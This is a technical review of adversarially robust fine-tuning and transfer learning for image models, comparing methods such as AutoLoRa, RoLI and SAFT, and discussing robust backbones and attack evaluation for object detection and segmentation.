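In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) diagnosed a different fault, concluding that the clean and adversarial objectives pull the backbone in different directions and make training unstable. Their baseline, TRADES, trains the backbone on both losses together. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two losses' gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. On the texture dataset DTD, the cosine was low for TRADES and somewhat higher for TWINS, which was also more robust.

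A low cosine doesn't by itself mean that the objectives conflict. Write $g_a$ for the adversarial gradient and $g_c$ for the clean one. A small step of size η against their sum changes the adversarial loss by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_a\rVert^2+g_a\cdot g_c\big)$$

The clean objective slows the fall in adversarial loss only when the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients is negative. When the gradients are orthogonal, the adversarial loss falls as fast as it would without the clean objective. Comparing two methods also can't establish that the angle between the gradients causes the difference in robustness.

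The remedy is to keep the clean gradient out of the backbone. LoRA normally freezes a backbone's weights θ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. AutoLoRa instead trains the whole backbone on attacked images and uses the correction as a temporary route for clean ones. Its loss is

$$\lambda_1 L\big(f_{\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,L\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,f_{\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

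The first term trains the branch to classify clean images, treating θ as a constant. The second trains the backbone to classify attacked images. The third trains the backbone to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the branch gives the clean original, so the backbone still learns about clean images indirectly. The two routes share a head, which receives both gradients. After training, the user discards the branch, which at rank 8 adds less than 5% more weights.

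AutoLoRa computes the loss weights from $p$, the branch's accuracy on clean training images, with $\lambda_1=1-p$ and $\lambda_2=6p$. At 30% accuracy these are 0.7 and 1.8, and at 90% they are 0.1 and 5.4. Early training therefore concentrates on the branch, and the backbone is trained to match the branch's predictions more closely once those predictions are accurate.

The learning rate starts at 0.01 and halves when robust accuracy on held-out images stalls. Training then resumes from the best checkpoint so far. The published rule for halving probably contains a misprint, because as written it halves the rate even if robust accuracy has risen in every epoch.

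The table compares the three methods on a robust ResNet-50. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Dataset | TRADES | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.33 / 51.67 | 86.50 / 51.73 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.25 / 28.26 | 65.52 / 28.37 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
| DTD | 52.99 / 23.35 | 54.22 / 23.88 | 53.35 / 25.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 62.68 / 12.73 | 63.64 / 14.41 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
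| CUB-200 | 57.27 / 23.09 | 63.58 / 23.71 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 | 66.78 / 42.17 | 69.41 / 42.27 | 69.85 / 42.63 |

AutoLoRa beats TWINS by an average of 1.2 points under AutoAttack but loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, it again gains 1.2 points under AutoAttack but loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, but for every method they reported the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the test images. This makes all the scores a little too high, and gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

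AutoLoRa's learning-rate schedule mainly saves effort. Adding it to TWINS changed robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points on the CIFAR datasets and lowered it by 1.3 points on DTD, compared with settings from a separate search for each dataset. AutoLoRa calls itself "parameter-free", which is generous, since someone still has to choose the rank, the constant 6 and an exponent on $p$. Raising that exponent from 1 to 5 cut PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 32.71% to 20.21%. However, the default values worked on all six datasets.

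### Robust linear initialization

Hua and colleagues attribute the problem to the new head's random initialization. Their remedy, robust linear initialization (RoLI), first trains the head on attacked images with the backbone frozen. It then fine-tunes the whole network, or small modules inside it, on attacked images, starting from the trained head.

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, for a robust Swin-B.

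| Dataset | Whole network, random head | Linear probe alone | Whole network after RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
| CUB-200 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
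| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 |

RoLI raises the average robust accuracy of full fine-tuning from 40.04% to 46.25%. Two-thirds of that gain comes from Stanford Dogs. On the other four datasets, the average rises from 43.9% to 46.4%, or 2.6 points.

A tougher baseline is to run both ordinary methods and keep the more robust one for each dataset. That would average 45.2%, only 1.0 point below RoLI. With a single recipe, RoLI does at least as well as the better of the two on every dataset and has higher clean accuracy on four of them. It requires two rounds of adversarial training, as does trying both methods.

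AutoAttack gives a similar picture. Hua and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and mostly 4/255 for the others.

| Dataset and budget | Whole network, random head | Linear probe alone | Whole network after RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9 | 26.6 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 31.8 | 18.4 | 32.7 |
| Caltech-256, 4/255 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| CUB-200, 4/255 | 49.7 | 40.4 | 52.1 |
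| Stanford Dogs, 4/255 | 42.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Stanford Dogs, 8/255 | 20.1 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

Their main average is 57.0%, compared with 48.3% for a random head, but it covers the first five rows, which use two different budgets. Without Stanford Dogs, the average gain is 3.1 points.

Starting from a head trained on clean images takes less compute than RoLI and sometimes gives much of the same benefit. On Caltech-256, it led to 52.85% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.13% from a random head and 55.42% from RoLI. On CIFAR-10, it gained only 0.2 points over a random head.

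Hua and colleagues also compare RoLI's 46.25% with 39.32% for AutoLoRa and 36.41% for TWINS, and call RoLI the new state of the art. But RoLI used Swin-B, while the two older methods used a ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many weights. Even with a random head and no special method, Swin-B averages 40.04%, more than either older method. Comparing the methods themselves would require running RoLI on the same ResNet-50.

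### Stanford Dogs is not a new task

On Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning after RoLI scores almost the same as the linear probe alone. Clean accuracy is identical, PGD accuracy differs by 0.12 points, and AutoAttack accuracy is the same at both budgets. Full fine-tuning therefore added almost nothing, and the 20.8-point gain over a random head comes from the probe. This may be because the search picked a learning rate ten times lower than with a random head, and early stopping kept the epoch with the best validation score, which may have been close to the start.

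The probe does so well because the backbone had already learned these classes. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues built Stanford Dogs from 20,580 ImageNet pictures of 120 breeds (*Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*). *Pelee* (2018), a paper on object detection for mobile devices, rebuilt the dataset from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet using the same class identifiers. All 120 breeds were there, with 150,466 training images, or about 12% of ImageNet's training set.

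Downstream datasets can also share individual photographs with ImageNet. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) describes Stanford Dogs as a subset of the ImageNet training data and therefore used a network pretrained without dogs. *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization* (2014) pretrained its baseline on a copy of ImageNet with the duplicates removed. As far as their descriptions show, the public robust backbones were pretrained without such filtering.

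If the overlap is as complete as this suggests, adversarial pretraining already included adversarially perturbed versions of the test photographs, labeled with the correct breed. A linear probe then only has to recover the mapping from features to breeds in the discarded ImageNet head, while full fine-tuning from a random head loses some of what pretraining learned. A useful baseline would be the original head restricted to its 120 dog classes, with no training on Stanford Dogs.

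Other datasets overlap with ImageNet much less. Kornblith and colleagues found copies of ImageNet training images in the test sets of CIFAR-10 (137 of 10,000 images), CIFAR-100 (229 of 10,000) and Cars (14 of 8,041). Removing the CIFAR-10 duplicates changed their best model's clean accuracy by only 0.02 points. CUB-200 may overlap more, given a warning on its download page, quoted in the blog post *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, that its pictures overlap with ImageNet's.

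The overlap between Stanford Dogs and ImageNet favors any method that preserves what the backbone learned in pretraining. Without Stanford Dogs, the average gain of TWINS over adversarial training shrinks from 2.18 to 1.5 points in clean accuracy and from 1.21 to 1.0 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoLoRa's lead over TWINS on ResNet-50 also shrinks, from 1.2 to 0.8 points.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* independently tests RoLI on this dataset, using a robust Swin-B from the same public collection. At 8/255, full fine-tuning after RoLI reached 36.56% under PGD, compared with 34.15% for the probe alone and 24.48% from a random head. At 4/255, RoLI reached 64.64% and the probe 68.96%, so full fine-tuning after the probe lowered robust accuracy. The probe's AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 was 52.8%, about 20 points below the figure Hua and colleagues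 reported. This gap may come from differences in training budget, image preparation or the exact checkpoint, and its size is a good reason not to rank methods across papers.

### Updating small parts of the network

The second stage doesn't have to update every weight. For a 768 × 768 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains a correction $BA$ with 24,576 parameters instead of all 589,824 weights. An adapter reduces a layer's output to a fraction of its width (one-eighth in these experiments), applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to full width and adds it to the original output. Tuning only the bias terms adds no new parameters to the network.

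The next table averages PGD accuracy from Hua and colleagues, with and without Stanford Dogs. All these methods also train the head.

| Parts updated | Five datasets: random head | Five datasets: RoLI | Without Dogs: random head | Without Dogs: RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 40.04 | 46.25 | 43.86 | 46.42 |
| Bias terms | 43.74 | 44.20 | 43.99 | 43.44 |
| LoRA | 42.17 | 44.37 | 42.90 | 43.77 |
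| Adapters | 42.43 | 43.34 | 42.48 | 42.39 |

With a random head, the large advantage of tuning the biases over tuning the whole network comes almost entirely from Stanford Dogs. RoLI does not reliably help the small modules. On CUB-200, it lowers the robust accuracy of all three by 1.5 to 4.2 points, perhaps because the frozen features suit that task poorly and the second stage starts too close to them.

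When RoLI is used with LoRA, the new module has to start with no effect to preserve the trained head's behaviour, and Hua and colleagues write that they set both $A$ and $B$ to zero. But each matrix's gradient is multiplied by the other matrix, so if both start at zero, neither can change. Their LoRA results on CIFAR-10 are 21 points above the linear probe, so the module did learn, and their code presumably differs from the description. Setting only one matrix to zero gives the module no initial effect and still lets it learn. RoLI leaves out visual prompts because they can't start with no effect, since even a prompt of zeros takes a share of the attention.

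Careful tuning can matter as much as any of these methods. On Caltech-256, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* got 57.78% accuracy under PGD from ordinary adapters with a random head. Hua and colleagues got 52.73% from adapters and 55.42% from full fine-tuning after RoLI. The difference is as large as most of the gaps between the methods, though some of it may come from reporting the best epoch on the test images.

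A newer approach drops the low-rank restriction. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) found that 5% of a ViT-B's weights received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its method, SAFT, adds up the size of each weight's adversarial gradient over one epoch, then freezes everything except the top 5% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. Its results on ViT-B are below, with clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

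| Dataset | Whole network | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT is nearly as robust as full fine-tuning here and clearly more robust than LoRA, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 4.4 points lower than full fine-tuning's. On Swin-B, its robust accuracy is also 2.7 points lower. The choice of weights matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 11.92% when training a random 5% of weights, 25.36% when choosing them by clean gradients, and 44.41% with SAFT. However, the important weights shift during training, and by epoch 10 only 56% of the original selection would still have qualified.

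Low resolution or unsuitable training settings are more plausible causes of LoRA's collapse on Tiny-ImageNet than distance from the pretraining data, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues give. Their explanation is unlikely because Tiny-ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures.

These results don't show what SAFT would add to a robust backbone, because SAFT started only from standard models with 0.00% robust accuracy. It also processed CIFAR images at 32 × 32, whereas RoLI used a robust Swin-B at 224 × 224 to reach 56.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. RoLI's result remains the better target, but the gap of nearly 15 points is weak evidence for comparing the two methods because their starting models and resolutions differed.

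Updating fewer parameters reduces memory use more than training time. SAFT's peak memory was 5.6 GiB, against 6.6 GiB for full fine-tuning, but each step took equally long. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports that adversarial linear probing of a Swin-B on Caltech-256 with a seven-step attack takes 12.0 hours, only 1.5 hours less than full fine-tuning. The same probe takes 0.7 hours on clean images, so nearly all the time goes into generating the attacks.

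### One attack step instead of seven

The same study therefore replaced PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step the size of the full perturbation budget. This cuts the passes through the network from eight to two per batch, and the study measured the expected fourfold saving.

FGSM training is distrusted because it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to defeat the one-step attack and suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. This happened when the study trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on Caltech-256 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B was stable at that budget and began to fail only at 12/255. Adapters stayed stable up to 12/255, bias tuning up to 16/255, and linear probing up to 32/255, the largest budget tested. The study argues that these methods are more stable because they can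 barely change the features, which leaves the network little room to learn a trick against FGSM.

Averaged over five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning the Swin-B, FGSM lost 0.39 points of robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255. It gained 0.35 and 1.21 points of clean accuracy, respectively. With ViT-B at 8/255, it lost 1.85 points of robust accuracy. The gap was also small under AutoAttack, averaging at most 0.5 points on the two datasets tested, Stanford Dogs and Flowers. Two common fixes for catastrophic overfitting, a random starting point and a penalty that aligns gradients, did not improve robustness, and the penalty took 51% more time.

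FGSM also works in both stages of RoLI. For full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, the table shows PGD accuracy in percent and total time at 8/255. Times at 4/255 were almost the same.

| Attack for the head | Attack for the whole network | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 64.64 | 36.56 | 749 |
| PGD | FGSM | 64.63 | 35.47 | 465 |
| FGSM | PGD | 65.73 | 37.35 | 466 |
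| FGSM | FGSM | 64.56 | 35.34 | 182 |

Using PGD throughout gains 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, but training takes about four times as long. PGD makes more difference in the second stage than in the first. Stanford Dogs is an easy test because it overlaps with ImageNet, but the averages over five datasets show the same pattern.

The study reports each run's best epoch, which can hide a late collapse. At 12/255, for example, full fine-tuning with FGSM had begun to overfit catastrophically, yet its best epoch was only 3.2 points behind PGD's. Models trained with FGSM are therefore worth checking against PGD during training. The stability results come only from robust backbones, and standard ones may behave differently.

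### A practical order of steps

1. Search the new task's test set for copies of ImageNet training images and remove them. Otherwise, a frozen backbone will look better than it is.
2. Choose a robust backbone pretrained at the budget of the expected attack, if one exists. For ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, Liu and colleagues got 27.71% under AutoAttack from a backbone pretrained at 8/255 and 23.47% from one pretrained at 4/255.
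3. Freeze the backbone and train the head with FGSM. Record its accuracy under PGD on validation images, because later stages don't always improve on it.
4. Fine-tune the whole network from that head, starting at a fifth to a tenth of the learning rate that suits a random head. If memory is short or the probe was already strong, try bias terms or adapters as well.
5. Keep whichever version is most robust on the validation images, including the probe from step 3.
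6. If another point of robust accuracy is worth a longer run, repeat step 4 with PGD. For a ResNet or another network with batch normalization, TWINS or AutoLoRa may add about as much.
7. Run AutoAttack on the test set once, after making all these choices.

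## Do robust backbones help object detection and segmentation?

Robust backbones help detection and segmentation only slightly on clean images, with a gain of about a quarter of a point of average precision on COCO, a large detection dataset. They help much more when the detection or segmentation network also trains on attacked images, adding roughly 5 to 13 points to detection scores under attack and about 4 to 6 points to segmentation scores. The evidence is inconclusive on whether adversarial pretraining helps with corruptions such as blur and snow.

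### Tasks and scores

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. Instance segmentation also marks which pixels belong to each object. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, without separating objects of the same class.

The metrics for all three tasks measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 100 × 100 pixels is 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

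Detectors assign a confidence to each box. Lowering the confidence required for a box to count finds more objects but lets in more false boxes. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found), averaged over classes. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The stricter COCO version, called AP below, averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted box meets four of these ten thresholds.

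The usual score for semantic segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU). A class's IoU is the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class, divided by the number that either belong to it or are labelled as it. mIoU is the average over classes. Pixel accuracy penalizes errors on rare classes less. If 90% of pixels are road and 10% are pedestrians, a network that labels everything "road" has 90% pixel accuracy but only 45% mIoU.

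### Where the backbone fits

A classifier needs one list of features per image, but a detector must also locate objects, so it takes grids of features, often from several depths of the backbone. In many designs, a module called a feature pyramid combines these grids, and a head turns them into boxes and classes. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN adds a pixel mask for each object. Segmentation networks such as UPerNet attach a decoder that labels every pixel.

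These added parts are much larger than a linear head. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) count about 23 million parameters in the ResNet-50 backbone of the detector DN-DETR and 20 million in the rest. So freezing a detector's backbone leaves far more parameters to train than linear probing does.

### Clean performance

Salman and colleagues, whose robust models gave modest gains in classification, also initialized Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with robust ResNet-50s, then trained them on clean images from PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and COCO (80 classes). The table gives AP on clean images, with the standard deviation over four runs for COCO.

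| Task and score | Standard backbone | Best robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| VOC detection, boxes | 52.80 | 53.87 |
| COCO detection, boxes | 39.80 ± 0.08 | 40.07 ± 0.10 |
| COCO instance segmentation, boxes | 40.67 ± 0.06 | 40.91 ± 0.15 |
| COCO instance segmentation, masks | 36.92 ± 0.08 | 37.08 ± 0.10 |

The gains on COCO are between 0.16 and 0.27 points. They are larger than chance alone would usually produce in four runs, but the way the backbone was chosen inflates them. Salman and colleagues tried every perturbation budget with a short training schedule, gave the best three a longer one, and reported the best of those. On VOC, they compared one standard backbone with the best of twelve robust ones. Even if all thirteen were equally good, the best of the twelve would score above the standard one by about 1.6 standard deviations of run-to-run noise on average, and they give no standard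 deviation for VOC.

*Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a Microsoft blog post about the same work, lists COCO detection scores of 39.61 for the standard backbone and 40.13 for the robust one. This gain of 0.52 is nearly twice the gain in the table, so the size of the effect depends on which runs one counts.

The training settings also put the standard baseline at a slight disadvantage. They came from a software package tuned for an older set of ResNet-50 weights, and the standard weights that Salman and colleagues used were known to do worse with that package. The older weights beat the best robust backbone by 0.07 points on COCO detection but did worse than it on the other tasks. A robust backbone therefore seems not to harm clean detection when the budget is well chosen, and any benefit on COCO is too small to matter to most users.

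The perturbation budget ε still has to be chosen carefully. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) fine-tuned all layers of four of the same ℓ2-robust ResNet-50s, with ε of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, on COCO and on ADE20K, a segmentation dataset with 150 classes. Clean performance fell as ε rose, which matches the results for classifying detailed photographs, where large budgets also hurt performance.

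### Corruptions with a frozen backbone

Yamada and Otani mainly studied corruptions, using 15 types in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow) and digital effects (such as contrast changes). If $P_{\text{clean}}$ is a network's clean score and $P_c$ its score under corruption $c$, the relative drop is

$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}P_c$$

Their main comparison is between an ordinary ResNet-50, two others (ANT and DeepAug+) whose ImageNet training included artificially distorted images, and Swin-T, a small Swin transformer of similar size with no special training for robustness. None of these backbones was adversarially trained. The table shows the relative drop (in percent, lower is better) with the backbone frozen. The last column is a simple average of the four groups.

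| Task and backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection: ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.09 | 44.00 | 21.17 | 17.59 | 29.7 |
| COCO detection: ANT | 21.90 | 39.25 | 17.70 | 16.22 | 23.8 |
| COCO detection: DeepAug+ | 16.39 | 29.25 | 15.49 | 11.27 | 18.1 |
| COCO detection: Swin-T | 18.01 | 38.18 | 17.90 | 10.12 | 21.1 |
| ADE20K segmentation: ordinary ResNet-50 | 48.98 | 29.42 | 17.01 | 25.68 | 30.3 |
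| ADE20K segmentation: ANT | 17.78 | 23.41 | 12.99 | 25.62 | 20.0 |
| ADE20K segmentation: DeepAug+ | 20.07 | 19.47 | 13.01 | 19.12 | 17.9 |
| ADE20K segmentation: Swin-T | 13.57 | 23.50 | 16.42 | 14.28 | 16.9 |

When frozen, both specially trained ResNets pass on much of their robustness to corruptions. The unmodified Swin-T does about as well as the better ResNet, with a larger average drop on COCO and a smaller one on ADE20K.

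### Corruptions after full fine-tuning

When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network, Swin-T had the smallest drop in performance on both detection and segmentation. ANT and DeepAug+ still beat the ordinary ResNet-50, but by less than one would expect from their ImageNet results. DeepAug+ had been the most robust of the four on corrupted ImageNet images.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but can't change the architecture. That is plausible, though they compared only two architectures and didn't train them identically. They fine-tuned Swin-T with its published settings and the ResNets with a software package's defaults and an adjusted learning rate. Larger Swin models generally had smaller drops, but the largest did worse than the middle one unless it was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k.

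On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust to corruptions after full fine-tuning, ahead of ANT, DeepAug+ and Swin-T, so extra robustness on ImageNet gave no advantage on this classification task. Yamada and Otani suspect that methods for resisting corruptions overfit ImageNet benchmarks.

Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserves more robustness, as one would expect if fine-tuning overwrites it. In a test with another specially trained ResNet-50, lower learning rates reduced the relative drop but also lowered the clean score.

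### Does adversarial pretraining help against corruptions?

Yamada and Otani conclude that robust backbones don't help object detection and segmentation. Among their four adversarially trained backbones, the one with ε = 0.1 had the smallest relative drop on corrupted ImageNet images. After fine-tuning on COCO and ADE20K, the order reversed, and the same backbone had the largest drop.

The reversal shows that robustness to corruptions on ImageNet is a poor guide to robustness on the new task. But it is an odd basis for saying that adversarial pretraining doesn't help. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is so small that the ε = 0.1 backbone is nearly a standard one. If that backbone loses the largest share of its performance, more adversarial training appears to reduce the drop.

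But a smaller relative drop needn't mean better results on corrupted images, because the higher-ε backbones also started from lower clean scores. One example comes from Yamada and Otani's experiments, where they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME, a method that distorts training images, on COCO with and without further PRIME distortions.

| Fine-tuning on COCO | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Relative drop |
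|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 36.42 | 28.30 | 22.29% |
| Images distorted by PRIME | 31.47 | 24.80 | 21.21% |

The second detector has the smaller relative drop, but the first is the better choice for bad weather because it scores 3.5 points higher on corrupted images. On ADE20K, fine-tuning with the same distortions did improve performance on corrupted images, raising mIoU from 28.56% to 30.56% with almost no change in clean mIoU.

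The same could be true of the adversarially trained backbones. Suppose one detector has a clean AP of 38 and loses 30% of it under corruption, while another has a clean AP of 34 and loses 25%. Their corrupted scores are 26.6 and 25.5, so the first is still better. If the second had a clean AP of 36 and the same 25% loss, it would score 27.0 and win. Ranking by relative drop puts the second detector first in both cases. Users care about the corrupted score itself and how it compares with that of a standard ResNet-50 fine-tuned the same way.

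Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested segmentation networks on almost 400,000 corrupted images and found that robustness mostly rose with clean performance. If that pattern also applies here, the smaller drops at higher ε may reflect something adversarial training does to the features, and not just that weaker networks have less performance to lose. This is only a hint, because the networks in that study differed in architecture rather than in adversarial pretraining.

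### Why attacks on segmentation are harder to evaluate

An attack on a segmentation network has to change the predictions for 100,000 pixels or more with a single perturbation, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one prediction. A weak attack that changes only some of the pixel predictions makes the network look robust. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) attributes part of the difficulty to the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally maximizes.

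PGD follows the gradient of the loss summed over all pixels:

$$\nabla_x\sum_a L_a=\sum_a\sum_k \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}$$

where $u_{ak}$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ at pixel $a$. For cross-entropy, the factor on the correct class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A pixel that is still safely correct, with $p=0.9$, gets a factor of size 0.1. A pixel that is already wrong, with $p=0.01$, gets 0.99. The attack thus spends most of its effort making wrong pixels more wrong.

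Croce and colleagues replace cross-entropy with three other losses, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence and masked cross-entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Its gradient shrinks to zero as the correct label's predicted probability $p$ approaches zero, so badly misclassified pixels have almost no influence. Masked cross-entropy ignores all misclassified pixels, but an ignored pixel can become correct again.

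The remaining loss targets mIoU, which has an extra complication. Because mIoU pools pixels from the whole test set, nobody can calculate one image's contribution separately. Croce and colleagues use an upper limit that does split up by image:

$$\text{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. For each class $s$, $TP_s$ counts the pixels correctly labelled $s$, $FP_s$ the pixels wrongly labelled $s$, $FN_s$ the pixels of class $s$ that the network missed, and $N_s=TP_s+FN_s$ all pixels of the class. Each correct pixel contributes in proportion to $1/N_s$, so the attack concentrates on rare classes, where a few wrong pixels lower mIoU the most.

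They also found that attacks sometimes got stuck when run at the intended budget. Their version starts at twice that budget, then drops to 1.5 times and finally to the intended budget, bringing the perturbation within the limit at each stage.

The SEA test suite runs three attacks for 300 steps each and keeps the most damaging results. On a weakly trained ADE20K network at ℓ∞ 1/255, the earlier attack CosPGD reduced pixel accuracy to 18.3%, while SEA reduced it to 0.8%. On a much more robust VOC network at 12/255, the earlier SegPGD attack reduced accuracy to 45.3%, while SEA reduced it to 28.1%. SEA uses three times as many steps in total as SegPGD, but one of its attacks, masked cross-entropy, cut accuracy to 31.5% with the same 300 steps as SegPGD. At 4/255, the choice of attack hardly mattered for that network (88.7% against 88.6%).

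Unlike AutoAttack, SEA includes no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients. Croce and colleagues don't expect this to be a problem for adversarially trained networks.

### Why attacks on detectors are harder to evaluate

A detector's loss has one part for classes and another for box positions, so an attacker can maximize either part or both. Li and colleagues attacked the class loss alone, the position loss alone, and both together with extra weight on some classes. Each attack used 20 steps of PGD, with a step size of one quarter of the perturbation budget.

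Earlier studies used attack steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, which made one defence, AARD, look far better than it was. AARD learns to recognize attacked images, and its published AP50 on VOC under the class attack was 41.5%. Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.7% by using smaller steps, with the same budget and the original code and weights. AARD apparently detected large perturbations but missed several small updates.

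Li and colleagues evaluated robustness only with PGD. They didn't use AutoAttack, because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification. A stronger attack would probably lower the robustness they report.

### Adversarial training for detectors

Li and colleagues start the detector from a robust ImageNet backbone, then adversarially train the whole detector, giving the backbone a tenth of the usual learning rate. To save time, they use Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training.

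The table compares several ways of training a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC. It gives AP50 on clean images and under the class attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. SGD and AdamW are optimizers.

| Starting point | Optimizer | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet backbone | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Detector trained on clean images | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
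| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Detector trained on clean images | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | One-tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing only the starting point, from a clean-trained detector to a robust backbone, adds 10.0 points under attack when training uses SGD at the full learning rate. The full recipe is 13.2 points ahead of the older approach in the second row. Higher clean performance explains only part of this gain, because the share of AP50 retained under attack also rises from 32% to 46%.

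The learning rate matters nearly as much as the backbone. With AdamW at the full rate, a robust backbone adds only 1.2 points under attack, presumably because large updates ruin its features. Freezing the backbone works much better, coming within about two points of the best result. Rates from a hundredth to a tenth of the full rate all gave between 30.8 and 32.2 points.

Starting from a robust backbone also helped on COCO, with three quite different detectors. Each cell gives AP50 after adversarial training, first on clean images and then under the class attack at ℓ∞ 4/255.

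| Detector | Standard backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

Some of these gains may come from the gentler learning rate, because the standard backbones used the older recipe. The benefit also depends on the attack. When the attacker targeted box positions, DN-DETR gained only 0.2 points from the robust backbone, while FCOS gained 10.5. The robust detectors are also still less accurate on clean images than the same detectors trained only on clean images, which have a clean AP50 of 61 to 62.

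### Does the backbone matter more than the detector?

Li and colleagues argue that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection modules. With a robust ResNet-50, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of one another under the class attack. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a robust ConvNeXt-T of similar size raises all three scores by 4 to 7 points.

That comparison also changes the architecture. A cleaner one uses two versions of ConvNeXt-T with different adversarial pretraining, which scored 44.4% and 48.8% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Faster R-CNN reached 29.8 points under attack with the less robust version and 32.4 with the more robust one. Robust accuracy on ImageNet therefore seems useful for choosing a detector's backbone.

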